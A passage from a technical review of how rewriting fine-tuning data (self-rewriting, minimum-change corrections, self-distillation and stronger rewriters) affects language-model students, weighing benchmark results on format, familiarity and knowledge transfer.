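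So part of the apparent benefit of self-rewriting is probably that it avoids damaging the student. A pretrained student without chat tuning has less of a style to lose, and there is less evidence about such students. *Shape of Thought* trained base models and found that Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B both reached 23% on MATH500 with model-written solutions, against 17% and 19% with human ones. The scores with human solutions only matched what the models achieved before fine-tuning, with four worked examples in the prompt. Having a language model paraphrase the human solutions also improved performance. However, a 27-billion-parameter model wrote the solutions in the main comparison, so that comparison doesn't separate the effect of familiar wording from the writer's ability.

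### When GPT-4 only corrects the student

Ren, Wu and Liu also tried the reverse, with the student answering each question first. Correct answers go into the training set unchanged, and GPT-4 fixes wrong ones with as few changes as possible. This "minimum change" data keeps most of the student's style and takes only corrections from GPT-4.

Trained on these answers, Mistral scored 56.2% on GSM8K, which closed 79% of the gap between training on human answers and training on GPT-4's own. Compared with training on GPT-4's answers, it scored slightly higher on algebra, and on the coding benchmarks it scored the same on MBPP (35.4%) and higher on HumanEval (40.9% against 36.5%). The corrected answers were also shorter than GPT-4's, averaging 134 tokens against 165. GPT-4's style and extra detail therefore seem to add little once the answers are correct and written in the student's own style.

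The corrections themselves matter a good deal. On GSM8K, Mistral scored 44.9% when trained only on the questions it could answer. Adding human solutions for the rest raised this to 49.1%, and replacing those solutions with corrected answers would raise it to about 56.2%. The sets don't match exactly, since the student had five attempts in one procedure and one in the other. On this reading, covering the hard questions adds about four points, and using corrected model-written answers instead of human ones adds another seven. Those seven points could include some of GPT-4's problem-solving as well as the change of style.

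The "minimum change" edits can also be extensive. In the published example, the student misreads a problem about writing a three-page letter to two friends twice a week, and GPT-4 replaces nearly all the reasoning because the error is in the first line. The paper also reports that GPT-4 often failed to correct the answer. The test shows that a student needs GPT-4's corrections more than its style, but it doesn't show how many of those corrections the student couldn't have made itself.

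### Self-distillation fine-tuning

Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that ran the ten-example experiments, turned self-rewriting into a general training method in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They wanted to stop catastrophic forgetting, in which a model trained on one task gets worse at others. They suspected that this happens because the training text differs from what the model would normally write.

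The student receives the instruction and the original answer, with the label "reference answer", and a request to write its own response using the reference as a guide. For maths, a filter compares the final results and restores the original answer if they differ. The student then trains in the usual way:

$$\tilde{y} \sim f_\theta(\,\cdot \mid c, x, y), \qquad L(\theta) = -\log f_\theta(\tilde{y}' \mid c, x)$$

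Here *c* is the task description, *x* the instruction, *y* the original answer and $\tilde{y}$ the rewrite. The training target $\tilde{y}'$ is the rewrite if it passes the filter and the original otherwise. Unlike Ren, Wu and Liu's procedure, this method keeps every question but leaves the hardest ones with human wording.

The main student was Llama-2-7B-chat. The "target" columns show the student's accuracy on the task it was trained for, and the last two columns show its AlpacaEval win rates. Its win rate before training was 66.0%.

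| Training data | Target, untuned | Target, original answers | Target, rewritten | Win rate, original answers | Win rate, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 29.4% | 31.9% | 34.4% | 23.4% | 66.7% |
| OpenFunctions (tool use) | 19.6% | 34.8% | 36.6% | 35.5% | 67.7% |
| MagiCoder (coding) | 13.4% | 18.9% | 18.3% | 76.5% | 76.1% |

The gains on the target tasks were small, at most 2.5 points. Training all of the model's weights on GSM8K instead of using LoRA reduced the gain to 0.2 points. These gains are well below Mistral's 7.6 points, but the students, prompts and filters also differed, and any of these differences could explain the gap.

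Rewriting had a much larger effect on the student's other abilities and its safety. Training on tool use with the original answers cut the student's GSM8K score from 29.4% to 21.5%, while the rewritten answers left it at 29.1%. Training on the original GSM8K answers lowered the share of safe responses to harmful requests with an adversarial suffix from 88.9% to 54.8%, while the rewritten answers lowered it only to 65.6%. In mixtures of original and rewritten answers, a higher share of rewrites kept both the student's weights and its outputs closer to where they had started.

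This offers another interpretation of large judged gains. The student's AlpacaEval win rate fell to 27.6% after training on the original Alpaca data, but was 65.1% after training on its own rewrites of that data. The 37-point difference involved no stronger model, and it is not far from the fifty points reported for ChatGPT's rewrites of the same dataset. But the student had started at 66.0%, so it learned nothing that raised its win rate and only kept the chat style it already had. The students in the GPT-4 Alpaca and Reflection-Tuning experiments were pretrained models without such a style, so Yang and colleagues' result doesn't explain those gains. It does show that comparison with a student trained on the original answers can be misleading unless the untuned student's score is also reported.

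### Versions from 2026

Work in 2026 has mostly moved from rewriting text to training the student to match a teacher's token probabilities. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) describes a method that uses one model as both teacher and student. Only the teacher's prompt includes an expert demonstration. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probability for each token towards the teacher's. The method is "on-policy", meaning the student trains on text it produces during training rather than on a fixed dataset.

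*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that its on-policy method does substantially better than training on answers the model writes in its teacher role. Training on such answers is close to self-rewriting. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) presents self-distillation as an alternative when a stronger teacher is unavailable or too expensive. *iSDFT* (2026) describes the demonstration-based method as the extreme case in which the student treats the teacher's probabilities as the final target instead of a direction in which to improve.

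Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, are less positive about on-policy training. Early in training, or in an unfamiliar domain, the student's own answers are often wrong, and the teacher's probabilities along a wrong answer may be a poor guide. Their alternative keeps the original answer word for word. At each token, the teacher role sees the full answer in its prompt and assigns probabilities to every possible next token, and the student learns to match them:

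$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot \mid x, y^*, y^*_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y^*_{<t})\big)$$

where $y^*$ is the original answer, $\bar\theta$ a slowly updated copy of the student's weights θ, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Ordinary fine-tuning treats every word other than the one in the answer as equally wrong. This loss lets the student keep some probability on other reasonable wordings.

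The table shows average accuracy on a tool-use task and three sets of science questions.

| Student | Untuned | Ordinary fine-tuning | On-policy self-distillation | Zhu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 46.6 | 68.9 | 63.7 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 53.9 | 71.9 | 63.5 | 73.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.0 | 70.5 | 41.4 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 58.5 | 71.2 | 69.0 | 72.6 |

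(The paper prints 66.4 for on-policy self-distillation with the smallest student, but its four scores average 63.7.)

The new method beat ordinary fine-tuning by 0.6 to 1.8 points. On-policy self-distillation did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with all four students, and left Llama-3.1-8B below its untuned score. But it caused less forgetting. After tool-use training, it had the best average on five general benchmarks with three of the four students. That could be partly because the students had learned less. A rival group ran the on-policy method for this comparison, and the method's designers might have got better results. Still, the pattern is similar to the one in 2024, with a small or negative effect on the new task and a clearer benefit for old abilities.

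*Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a controlled comparison between the student and a larger teacher, though its method isn't rewriting because it uses no reference answers. The student writes 16 candidate answers to a question, a frozen teacher assigns each a probability, and the student trains most on the most probable candidates. The researchers ran this twice on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, once with the 7B model of the same family as teacher and once with a frozen copy of the student.

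| Teacher | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None (untuned student) | 49.75 | 57.88 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 58.25 | 67.63 |
| The student itself | 59.88 | 73.25 |

The student gained 15.4 points on GSM8K using only its own probabilities. Its lead over the version with the larger teacher is only about 1.5 standard errors on GSM8K and less on MATH500, so the safest conclusion is that the larger teacher didn't help. The larger teacher could hardly have passed on new methods, because it never wrote any text. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also warn that this model family improves under many training signals, including rewards unrelated to correctness. Still, the result shows that a 15-point gain on GSM8K can occur without outside knowledge.

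### Why low perplexity isn't enough

If familiarity were sufficient, a student would learn most from text that it had written itself. A short calculation shows that it wouldn't. Suppose a student *M* samples answers *r* to a question *q* and trains on all of them without a filter. The average update at the start is

$$\mathbb{E}_{r \sim P_M}\big[\nabla \log P_M(r \mid q)\big] = \sum_r \nabla P_M(r \mid q) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

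Training a student model on its own ordinary output doesn't change it on average. Self-written text can improve the student only if something makes it differ from that output, such as a human solution in the prompt, a filter for correct answers, or a weighting towards more probable answers. Familiar wording can make a good answer easier to learn from and help preserve the student's other abilities, but the answer must still contain something worth learning.

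Experiments also show that more familiar data can give worse results. In the appendix to Ren, Wu and Liu's paper, the Claude-written GSM8K dataset most familiar to Mistral was the one that added detail in the human style, with a perplexity of 2.01. Training on it gave Mistral a score of 52.3%, the second-lowest among Claude's five datasets. Claude's restatements were the least familiar and gave the highest score.

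Ren, Chen and Liu found more such cases in 2025. Mistral scored 62.7% on GSM8K with step-by-step answers at a perplexity of 2.09, and 59.2% with Claude's direct answers at 1.96. Llama 3 scored 56.0% and 49.5% on MATH with a similar pair, and the answers with lower perplexity again gave the lower score. They propose a measure called self-aligned perplexity instead. They have the student answer a different question from the same dataset, then put that answer in the prompt as an example of its style before measuring perplexity. Text that differs from the student's own writing then gets a higher perplexity, and the measure ranks both pairs correctly.

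The practical benefit was small, though. Choosing an answer-writing strategy by self-aligned perplexity gave an average accuracy of 64.2%, compared with 63.0% for the average strategy and about 63.5% for the best single one. The choice also mattered more on some tasks than others. With Qwen2.5-7B, the best and worst strategies were 11.8 points apart on a tool-use benchmark but less than two on GSM8K. Strategies differed most where the student was still improving with more data, so the large effects of wording on GSM8K in 2024 may not hold for later students that have little left to learn from it.

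Correctness also matters when familiarity is roughly equal. In *Shape of Thought*, one task was to reach a target number by combining given numbers, which the students could almost never do before training. Training on solutions with wrong final answers raised three students' accuracy to between 16% and 21%, while training on solutions from the same model with correct final answers raised it to between 34% and 38%.

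Other recent evidence is suggestive but less direct. *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026) found that smaller students learned better from summaries by Qwen3-14B than from those by GPT-5-mini or legal experts, and connects this with the Qwen summaries' lower perplexity. The students in that analysis came from the same model family as Qwen3-14B, so its summaries could have suited them for several reasons. *Does This Look Familiar to You?* (2025) reports that unfamiliar data improved performance on multiple-choice and reading tasks but harmed text generation. It measures familiarity from a model's internal representations, as a sign of what the model knows, so its results concern which material to train on, not how to word a given answer.

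### Form, or a third explanation?

A gain from familiar wording is a format effect whenever the content stays the same, as it was meant to in the paraphrase test. The change in form made the answers familiar, so Mistral's 5.3-point gain on GSM8K can't easily be credited to familiarity instead of form.

But elaboration can also make text more familiar. Adding steps to the human GSM8K solutions in the human style cut their perplexity from 4.54 to 2.59, because each step makes the next one easier to predict. Familiarity is therefore better seen as a way that both form and elaboration can help than as something separate that a rewriter adds. One plausible mechanism, which Yang and colleagues measured, is that familiar text changes the student's weights less and so disturbs fewer of the abilities the student already has.

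The distinction still matters because the two ideas predict different results for other students. A clear layout should help any student, while wording that helps because it is familiar should help the students it is familiar to, so the best version for one student may be a poor choice for another.

The minimum-change data allow a small test of this, because Ren, Wu and Liu trained each student both on its own corrected answers and on the other student's. On average, each student's own answers were more familiar to it (2.47 against 3.51 for Mistral and 2.75 against 3.32 for Llama-2, where lower means more familiar). If familiarity to the particular student were decisive, each should have learned more from its own answers. Llama-2 did so on four of five tasks, but Mistral did so on only two, and most of the differences were under two points.

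So these students seem to benefit mainly from a writing style that language models share, and only a little from their own. Ren, Wu and Liu suggest that models share this style because they are trained on overlapping text. If so, a stronger rewriter's answers already have most of the familiarity that self-rewriting provides, and the gains from the two overlap.

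## Knowledge and corrections that the rewriter adds

On GSM8K, training Mistral-7B on its own rewrites of the human solutions produced about half the gain that training it on GPT-4's answers did. The other half may have come from knowledge that only GPT-4 had. This is hard to check because a student model can answer more questions correctly either by learning something new or by making better use of knowledge it already had.

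### Imitating ChatGPT

The best-known evidence against transfer comes from *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), in which Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Their broad dataset contained about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online, 27,000 answers from an existing research corpus and 10,000 exchanges with chatbots on Discord. They also had ChatGPT write a targeted dataset of 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions answerable from Wikipedia.

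The students trained on the broad data learned ChatGPT's style very well. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the untuned LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, and the student trained on the most data did 81% of the time. When ChatGPT answered the same prompts a second time, it used a list 83% of the time. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

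However, the broad data didn't improve scores on MMLU, the HumanEval coding test or Natural Questions, and adding more of it didn't help. The table shows the Natural Questions scores, including ChatGPT's score of 31.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untuned student) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT data | 10 | 15 |
| Targeted ChatGPT data | 22 | 27 |

A student model's answer can sound right but be wrong. Asked how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another, one student model wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but Gudibande and colleagues describe the content as completely inaccurate.

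These results limit what we can infer about a student's knowledge from its popularity with raters, but they don't show that knowledge can't be transferred. Most of the conversations had nothing to do with the facts in the benchmark, and a student can't learn who sang a particular song from an answer about cover letters. The benchmark also requires an exact match with a short reference answer, so a student that has learned to answer conversationally may lose points even when it is correct. The researchers blame the falling scores on a mismatch between conversational training data and the benchmarks. They also compared each student with its untuned version, whereas the more relevant comparison for rewriting is with a student trained on different answers to the same questions.

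Training on the targeted data closed 7 of the 11 points between LLaMA 13B and ChatGPT, but much of this gain may come from format rather than added knowledge. The 6,000 questions can cover only a small part of the material in a benchmark based on Wikipedia. ChatGPT was also instructed to keep every answer to a few words, and short answers score better on the benchmark. The paper gives conflicting accounts of the test prompt, with three example questions in one place and none in another. If there were none, the prompt gave the untuned models no indication that answers should be so short. Adding a few short examples to the prompt might have produced a similar gain.

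This reading fits the paper's view that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to extract knowledge it already has. On that view, answers containing facts the student doesn't know may even do harm by training it to state things it can only guess. A stronger rewriter could make this worse by adding more such facts.

### Scores for separate skills

The results for students trained on GPT-4 Alpaca seem to differ. *FLASK* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 score models from 1 to 5 on 12 skills, including factuality, logical correctness and readability. The test has 1,740 instructions from 122 datasets. For each instruction, the judge sees a reference answer and scores only the three skills that matter most. LLaMA 13B trained on GPT-4's answers beat LLaMA 13B trained on InstructGPT's answers on every skill, but scored below GPT-3.5 on all of them.

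This comparison is closer to the rewriting question than the imitation study, because both students trained on the same instructions. GPT-4 is also a more reliable judge when it has a reference answer. Without one, the rank correlation between its scores and human scores fell from 0.68 to 0.52.

Some skills are much easier to judge than others. The table compares GPT-3.5 with Vicuna 13B, a LLaMA model trained on 70,000 GPT-3.5 conversations. The last two columns show how closely GPT-4's scores follow human scores, and how strongly 12 models' scores correlate with their average answer length.

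| Skill | Vicuna 13B | GPT-3.5 | Correlation with human scores | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical correctness | 2.57 | 3.77 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Factuality | 3.37 | 3.90 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Completeness | 3.44 | 3.79 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Conciseness | 4.36 | 4.56 | 0.51 | −0.73 |
| Readability | 4.65 | 4.86 | 0.22 | 0.47 |

Vicuna came close to its teacher in readability and conciseness but stayed far behind in logical correctness. Ye and colleagues take this as confirmation that students imitate style more easily than factuality. The result is reasonable evidence of what Vicuna still lacks, but it doesn't show how much training improved each skill, because the table has no scores for LLaMA before training and most models may do well on readability.

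Among such scores, a gain in logical correctness would be the most convincing evidence that GPT-4 passed on knowledge, since GPT-4 and people largely agree on it and it depends little on length. But GPT-4 was judging its own student, and the human raters scored only the student trained on InstructGPT's answers.

The conciseness result is also suspicious. GPT-4's training answers were much longer than InstructGPT's, so the student trained on them probably wrote longer answers too. Wordier models generally score lower on conciseness, yet this student scored higher. Its answers may have contained less padding for their length, but GPT-4, which was also the judge, may have rated all the skills partly on a general impression.

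The choice of judge matters especially for factuality. When Ye and colleagues used Claude instead of GPT-4 as the judge, the gap between Vicuna and the commercial models in logic and factuality shrank considerably. Human raters had found a large gap, so Claude was probably missing errors.

Even if a perfect judge found that the student trained on GPT-4's answers makes fewer factual errors, we wouldn't know why. The student may have learned facts from GPT-4, or it may have learned to write full answers that include more of what it already knew. Ye and colleagues found something similar with a student trained on Flan V2, a dataset of mostly short answers. That student did badly overall, but much of its deficit disappeared on questions whose reference answers had fewer than five words.

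Another result suggests that models learn facts and style at different points in training. When Ye and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B on ChatGPT conversations for several epochs, it learned most skills in the first epoch. After that, its factuality and logical correctness continued to improve while its readability declined. Gudibande and colleagues trained their students for only one epoch, which may have been enough for style but not for facts.

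### Which facts fine-tuning can teach

To find out what a student can learn, researchers need to control which facts are in the training data. After comparing tones and Wikipedia articles, Zhao and colleagues did this by building sets of 20, 200 or 4,000 facts about real entities, invented entities and personas for the model to adopt. They fine-tuned nearly 700 Gemini 1.5 models on these sets. Each fact was numerical, categorical or emotional, and the training text presented the facts as questions and answers, longer conversations, role-play, encyclopedia-style articles or worked reasoning problems.

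They used about 10,000 characters of text per fact in every format, and kept only test questions that a model could answer five times out of five with the facts in its prompt. Poor scores therefore mean that the student failed to learn or use a fact, not that the question was too hard.

Questions and answers were generally the best format, and articles were among the worst. Students trained on questions and answers even filled in blanks in encyclopedia articles better than students trained on such articles. A student can therefore learn much more from a document after it is turned into questions and answers, even if the facts stay the same.

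A student's higher score on a knowledge test after training on rewritten data is not enough to show that the rewriter added knowledge. The rewriter may have supplied new facts, or it may have put facts already in the original data into a form the student could learn from. This makes it harder to separate the effect of better format from that of distilled knowledge.

Students also had more trouble learning numbers than categories, though their wrong numbers nearly always had the right order of magnitude. One student gave 912 as the number of donors to a campaign when the answer was 578. Such a student has learned what a plausible answer looks like but not the correct answer, much like the students that imitated ChatGPT.

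Students also struggled to use new facts in multi-step reasoning, even facts they could state when asked directly. Training on reasoning examples helped most with reasoning tests but led to weaker recall on direct questions. In worked solutions, a rewriter often introduces a fact or rule as an intermediate step. The student may learn to use it in similar problems but fail to recall it when asked directly, so a quiz on the added facts could miss some of what the student learned.

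Accuracy fell steadily as the number of facts grew from 20 to 4,000, even though the amount of training text and the number of epochs also grew. Rewritten instruction data is a much less favourable case. The 10,000 characters devoted to a single fact are roughly the length of 15 GPT-4 Alpaca answers, while a fact that the rewriter adds to an ordinary dataset may appear in one sentence of one answer, among tens of thousands of other facts.

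Methods may be easier to transfer than facts for the same reason. A set of rewritten maths solutions can repeat the same method for percentages hundreds of times, much like a small set of facts with many examples each. But Zhao and colleagues didn't test methods, and their weak results for reasoning are a reason for caution. The closest evidence is that GPT-4's corrections helped Mistral in the minimum-change test, though Mistral might have made some of them without GPT-4.

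### Adding facts from a search

Some rewriting pipelines search for facts to add. If the facts matter, removing the search should reduce the gain from rewriting. *Reformatted Alignment* tested this with LLaMA-2-13B and the Open-Platypus data. GPT-4, given the correct answers, rated the factuality of the student's answers to 100 Natural Questions items on a scale of 1 to 10. The knowledge column averages two benchmark sets, Big Bench Hard and AGIEval.

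| Training answers | Factuality | Knowledge benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.1 | 39.65 |
| Rewritten without search | 5.3 | 40.6 |
| Rewritten with search | 5.5 | 41.35 |
| Rewritten with search, even where the format didn't suit the question | 5.6 | 39.8 |

The factuality differences are tiny for a test with 100 questions, so they are weak evidence that rewriting and the search each account for half of the gain. Answers to factual questions are mostly right or wrong, so the individual ratings probably vary a lot. If their standard deviation is 4, each average has a standard error of 0.4, as large as the whole gain from 5.1 to 5.5.

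Removing the search also doesn't remove every source of new facts, because gpt-3.5-turbo still rewrites the answers and can add facts of its own. It isn't obvious how the search could help on this test, since Open-Platypus mostly contains science and logic problems, and web results for them would rarely answer a general-knowledge question. If the gain from the search is real, it may come more from a change in how the student answers than from the facts in its training data.

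A cybersecurity project gives better evidence, since its test questions closely match its training data and need no LLM judge. Levi, Ohayon and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models*, started with SecKnowledge, a set of about 403,000 security questions and answers. Many of the answers came from templates and explained little. The researchers had gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, rewrite the answers, and trained models called CyberPal 2.0 on the result.

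Their pipeline extends ReAlign in two ways. First, a language model drafts a format for each of the dataset's 105 tasks, and security experts test and edit it. Second, the pipeline searches for missing information. One prompt generates two search queries, another keeps only the queries likely to fill a gap in the original answer, and the rewriter receives up to four retrieved documents.

Levi and colleagues tested parts of the pipeline on Qwen3-4B-Base. The table shows average accuracy on nine cybersecurity benchmarks.

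| Training answers | Formats | Search | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SecKnowledge | – | – | 68.60 |
| Rewritten | General-purpose | Yes | 70.04 |
| Rewritten | Expert-edited | No | 71.11 |
| Rewritten | Expert-edited | Yes | 72.68 |

(The paper also gives a score of 65.19 for "Qwen3-4B base", but its main results list the same figure for the developer's tuned version, so it may not be the score of the model these students started from.)

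The search added 1.6 points, raising the score from 71.11 to 72.68. The version that scored 70.04 also used the search, so its score does not show the effect of reformatting alone. The 2.6-point difference between that version and the one that scored 72.68 comes from the expert formats.

The table lacks a version with general-purpose formats and no search, which would test plain reformatting. If search also added 1.6 points with general-purpose formats, the missing version would score about 68.5, no better than the original answers. The effects may not simply add, and differences of a point or two could partly be due to chance. Still, the table gives little reason to think that plain reformatting would have helped much.

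The gain from the expert formats also reflects more than formatting. These formats specify which reasoning steps an answer should contain, so they carry some of the experts' knowledge of how to solve the task. They also require the rewriter to know enough to supply new content. In one example, the original answer lists three skills needed for an attack and rates the level of each as low or medium. The new answer explains how the attack works, then defines each skill and describes its difficulty and its effect on the attack's success.

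It is unknown how much of this content was new to a 4-billion-parameter student. Some of the gain could also come from elaboration, because the test prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning and the original answers showed little of it. Replacing gpt-oss-120b with Llama-4-Maverick gave nearly the same average, 72.32, so the gain probably doesn't depend on knowledge specific to one rewriter.

### Rewriters trained to stay faithful

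Instead of adding facts and measuring the effect, one can try to stop the rewriter from adding any. The most developed example is for pretraining text rather than instruction data. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *RePro*, trained small models to rewrite web pages so that new language models could learn more from them. They used reinforcement learning, in which the rewriter produces several versions of a page and training makes the higher-scoring versions more probable. The score for a rewrite *x′* of a page *x* is

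$$r(x,x') = 3\,[Q(x') - Q(x)] + \mathbf{1}[B(x,x') \ge 0.65] + \mathbf{1}[S(x,x') = 1] + \mathbf{1}[L(x') \le 1.25\,L(x)]$$

where *Q* is a quality rating from another language model, *B* is BERTScore (a measure of similarity in meaning), *S* is 1 if the two texts have the same structure, and *L* is length. Each bold **1** equals one if the condition in the brackets holds and zero otherwise.

Under these weights, an unfaithful rewrite can score as high as a faithful one. For a page with a quality rating of 3, a rewrite that raises the rating to 4 and passes all three checks scores 6, and so does one that raises it to 5 and fails every check. In practice, the three checks still made a large difference. Average BERTScore was 0.75 for the trained rewriter, 0.69 for the same model with only a prompt, and 0.56 for a rewriter trained without the BERTScore reward.

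Yu and Xiong then pretrained 400-million-parameter models on equal amounts of original and rewritten text. The scores below are accuracies rescaled so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect score is 100.

| Text added to the original web pages | Reading comprehension | World knowledge | All 22 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 | 20.1 | 19.0 |
| Rewrites, trained for quality only | 6.8 | 20.4 | 19.5 |
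| Rewrites, trained for quality and faithfulness | 7.2 | 21.2 | 21.7 |
| Questions and answers from a larger model | 11.2 | 23.0 | 20.8 |

The rewriter in the second and third rows is based on Qwen3-4B. For the last row, Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote questions and answers from high-quality pages without any reward for faithfulness. These gave the best world-knowledge score but a lower overall score than the faithful rewrites. Yu and Xiong think much of the benefit likely came from the larger model's own knowledge.

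That is possible, but the experiment doesn't measure it. The last row differs from the others in the size of the model that wrote the data, the choice of pages and the format. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that the question-and-answer format alone could raise a knowledge score. Reading comprehension also improved the most with this data. Those tasks supply the passage that contains the answer, so extra world knowledge should matter much less there than practice at answering questions.

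Comparing the two trained rewriters also gives little support to the idea that unfaithful text carries more knowledge. Qwen3-4B could add its own knowledge when trained without the faithfulness rewards, yet the world-knowledge score was slightly lower than when it was trained with them. A 4-billion-parameter model may have little knowledge to add, or the quality rating may have rewarded polished writing more than facts. Yu and Xiong also tried training the rewriter on GPT-4o's rephrasings first, which they suspect brought in some distilled knowledge. This raised the world-knowledge score by only half a point and lowered the overall score.

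These results don't carry over directly to fine-tuning. A model in pretraining starts with no knowledge, so the distinction between elaboration and transferred knowledge hardly applies. But the faithfulness checks could be useful for instruction data. ReAlign's much longer GSM8K solutions, for example, would mostly fail the length check.

The checks catch lost content better than added content. BERTScore compares whole texts, so one wrong number in a long answer would barely change the score. Yu and Xiong's separate faithfulness test counts how many of a page's key points the rewrite supports, omits or contradicts, so a new claim that contradicts none of them doesn't affect the result. A 400-word answer could gain 100 words of new facts and still pass the length check. Showing that a rewriter has added no knowledge would also require checking that the original supports each statement in the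 rewritten answer.

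## Whether a stronger rewriter produces better training data

If rewriting improves training data by adding the rewriter's knowledge, the student's score should keep rising as the rewriter gets stronger. If the gain comes from better format, the score should level off once the rewriter is strong enough to follow the format instructions. Researchers can test this by having models of several sizes rewrite the same data and training a copy of the student on each version.

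Neither pattern would settle the question, though, because stronger models also follow format instructions better and make fewer mistakes, so scores can keep rising without any transferred knowledge. Suppose each original solution contains ten numbers that the rewriter has to carry over. A rewriter that copies each number correctly 97% of the time gets all ten right in 74% of solutions, and one that does so 99.7% of the time gets all ten right in 97%. The second rewriter produces a much cleaner dataset without adding any knowledge to the original solutions.

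A flat curve is also ambiguous, because the rewriter could still be transferring knowledge. Even the smallest rewriter may know the grade-school methods the student lacks, and so already transfer everything that could raise the test score. Or a larger rewriter may add more knowledge but write in a style less familiar to the student, so that the two effects cancel out.

### Rewriters that differ in size and tuning

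*Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* compares three rewriters in a small test. Its method takes documents from the web, has one model write an instruction that each document could answer, and has another rewrite the document as an answer. The usual rewriter is Llama-2-70B-chat, Meta's chat-tuned model from 2023. The researchers also tried Llama-2-7B-chat and a 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 that they had tuned on only 3,200 conversations. They trained Llama-2-7B students on 3,200 or 6,400 rewritten answers. Students trained on the 70B chat model's rewrites had the highest win rates on AlpacaEval.

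The paper suggests that a good rewriter may need to be well aligned and have significant knowledge. The lightly tuned model's results support the part about alignment. It had the same pretraining as the 70B chat model, so it presumably had about as much knowledge, and a lack of facts is unlikely to explain its worse rewrites. It probably followed the prompt less well, or wrote in a style that GPT-4, the judge, rated lower.

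Comparing the 7B chat model with the 70B version gives much weaker evidence about the role of knowledge, because the 7B model knows less but is probably also worse at following a long prompt, organising an answer and copying details without mistakes. Adding a lightly tuned 7B model as a fourth rewriter would show whether the effects of size and tuning are additive, but it wouldn't separate knowledge from the other effects of size either.

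The rewriter is supposed to copy text where possible and try not to add new facts, so it isn't obvious that its knowledge should help. Yet the 70B chat model added a lot. It turned a one-sentence announcement that Apple had bought the music app Shazam into an eight-paragraph press release, with quotations from both companies' chief executives that don't appear in the original. A smaller model might have added less, but these quotations don't count as useful knowledge.

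A rewriter often doesn't need to know the facts, because the source document supplies them. For example, one instruction asks when the Chicago Symphony Orchestra first toured Russia and Eastern Europe. The source web page gives the date as November 1990, and the rewritten answer keeps it. When the same 70B model answered without the page, it gave 1971 and described recordings that the page doesn't mention.

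This may help explain why rewriting did better than answering from scratch with the same model. With 25,600 examples each, a Llama-2-70B student won 90.2% of its AlpacaEval comparisons after training on rewrites and 87.6% after training on fresh answers, even though the fresh answers were longer. The rewrites also gave it a higher MMLU score (62.7 against 60.8). But with length controlled, the two win rates were almost equal (17.9% and 17.8%).

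### Teachers that answer from scratch

The largest comparison of model strength on instruction data, *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), used regeneration, so its teachers had no old answer to work from. Models from seven families answered the same 100,000 instructions, and the study used twenty teachers in all. The students were five pretrained models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, plus Llama-3.1-8B in a follow-up.

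The table shows some of the results. Each score is the average of the student's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 and its win rate on Arena-Hard. (For Llama-3.1-8B, the paper's own averages also include the uncorrected AlpacaEval win rate, so they differ slightly from these.)

| Teacher | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 12.9 | 10.7 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
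| Gemma 2, 9B | 10.9 | 16.6 | 13.6 | 24.6 |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 11.5 | 14.9 | 12.1 | 25.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 5.3 | 9.1 | 6.5 | 14.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 6.6 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 405B | 6.5 | 10.6 | 7.7 | 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 6.7 | 19.8 | 8.7 | 13.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 9.0 | 16.1 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 8.0 | 14.1 | 11.0 | 23.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 7.8 | 15.8 | 10.7 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 11.7 | 18.8 | 15.0 | 30.3 |

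Xu and colleagues' main finding, which they call the Larger Models' Paradox, is that a larger teacher doesn't always produce a better student than a smaller one from the same family. The clearest case is Qwen2, which isn't in the table. Its 7B model was a better teacher than its 72B model for all five of the original students, by up to 2.6 points. Gemma 2 9B was a better teacher than Gemma 2 27B for four of the five, by 0.7 to 1.7 points.

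The comparison between the 70B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 is less convincing. Four of the five students did better with the 70B model as the rewriter, but by only 0.1 to 0.7 points. When the researchers trained one student on four different samples of the same dataset, its average score varied by 0.9 points.

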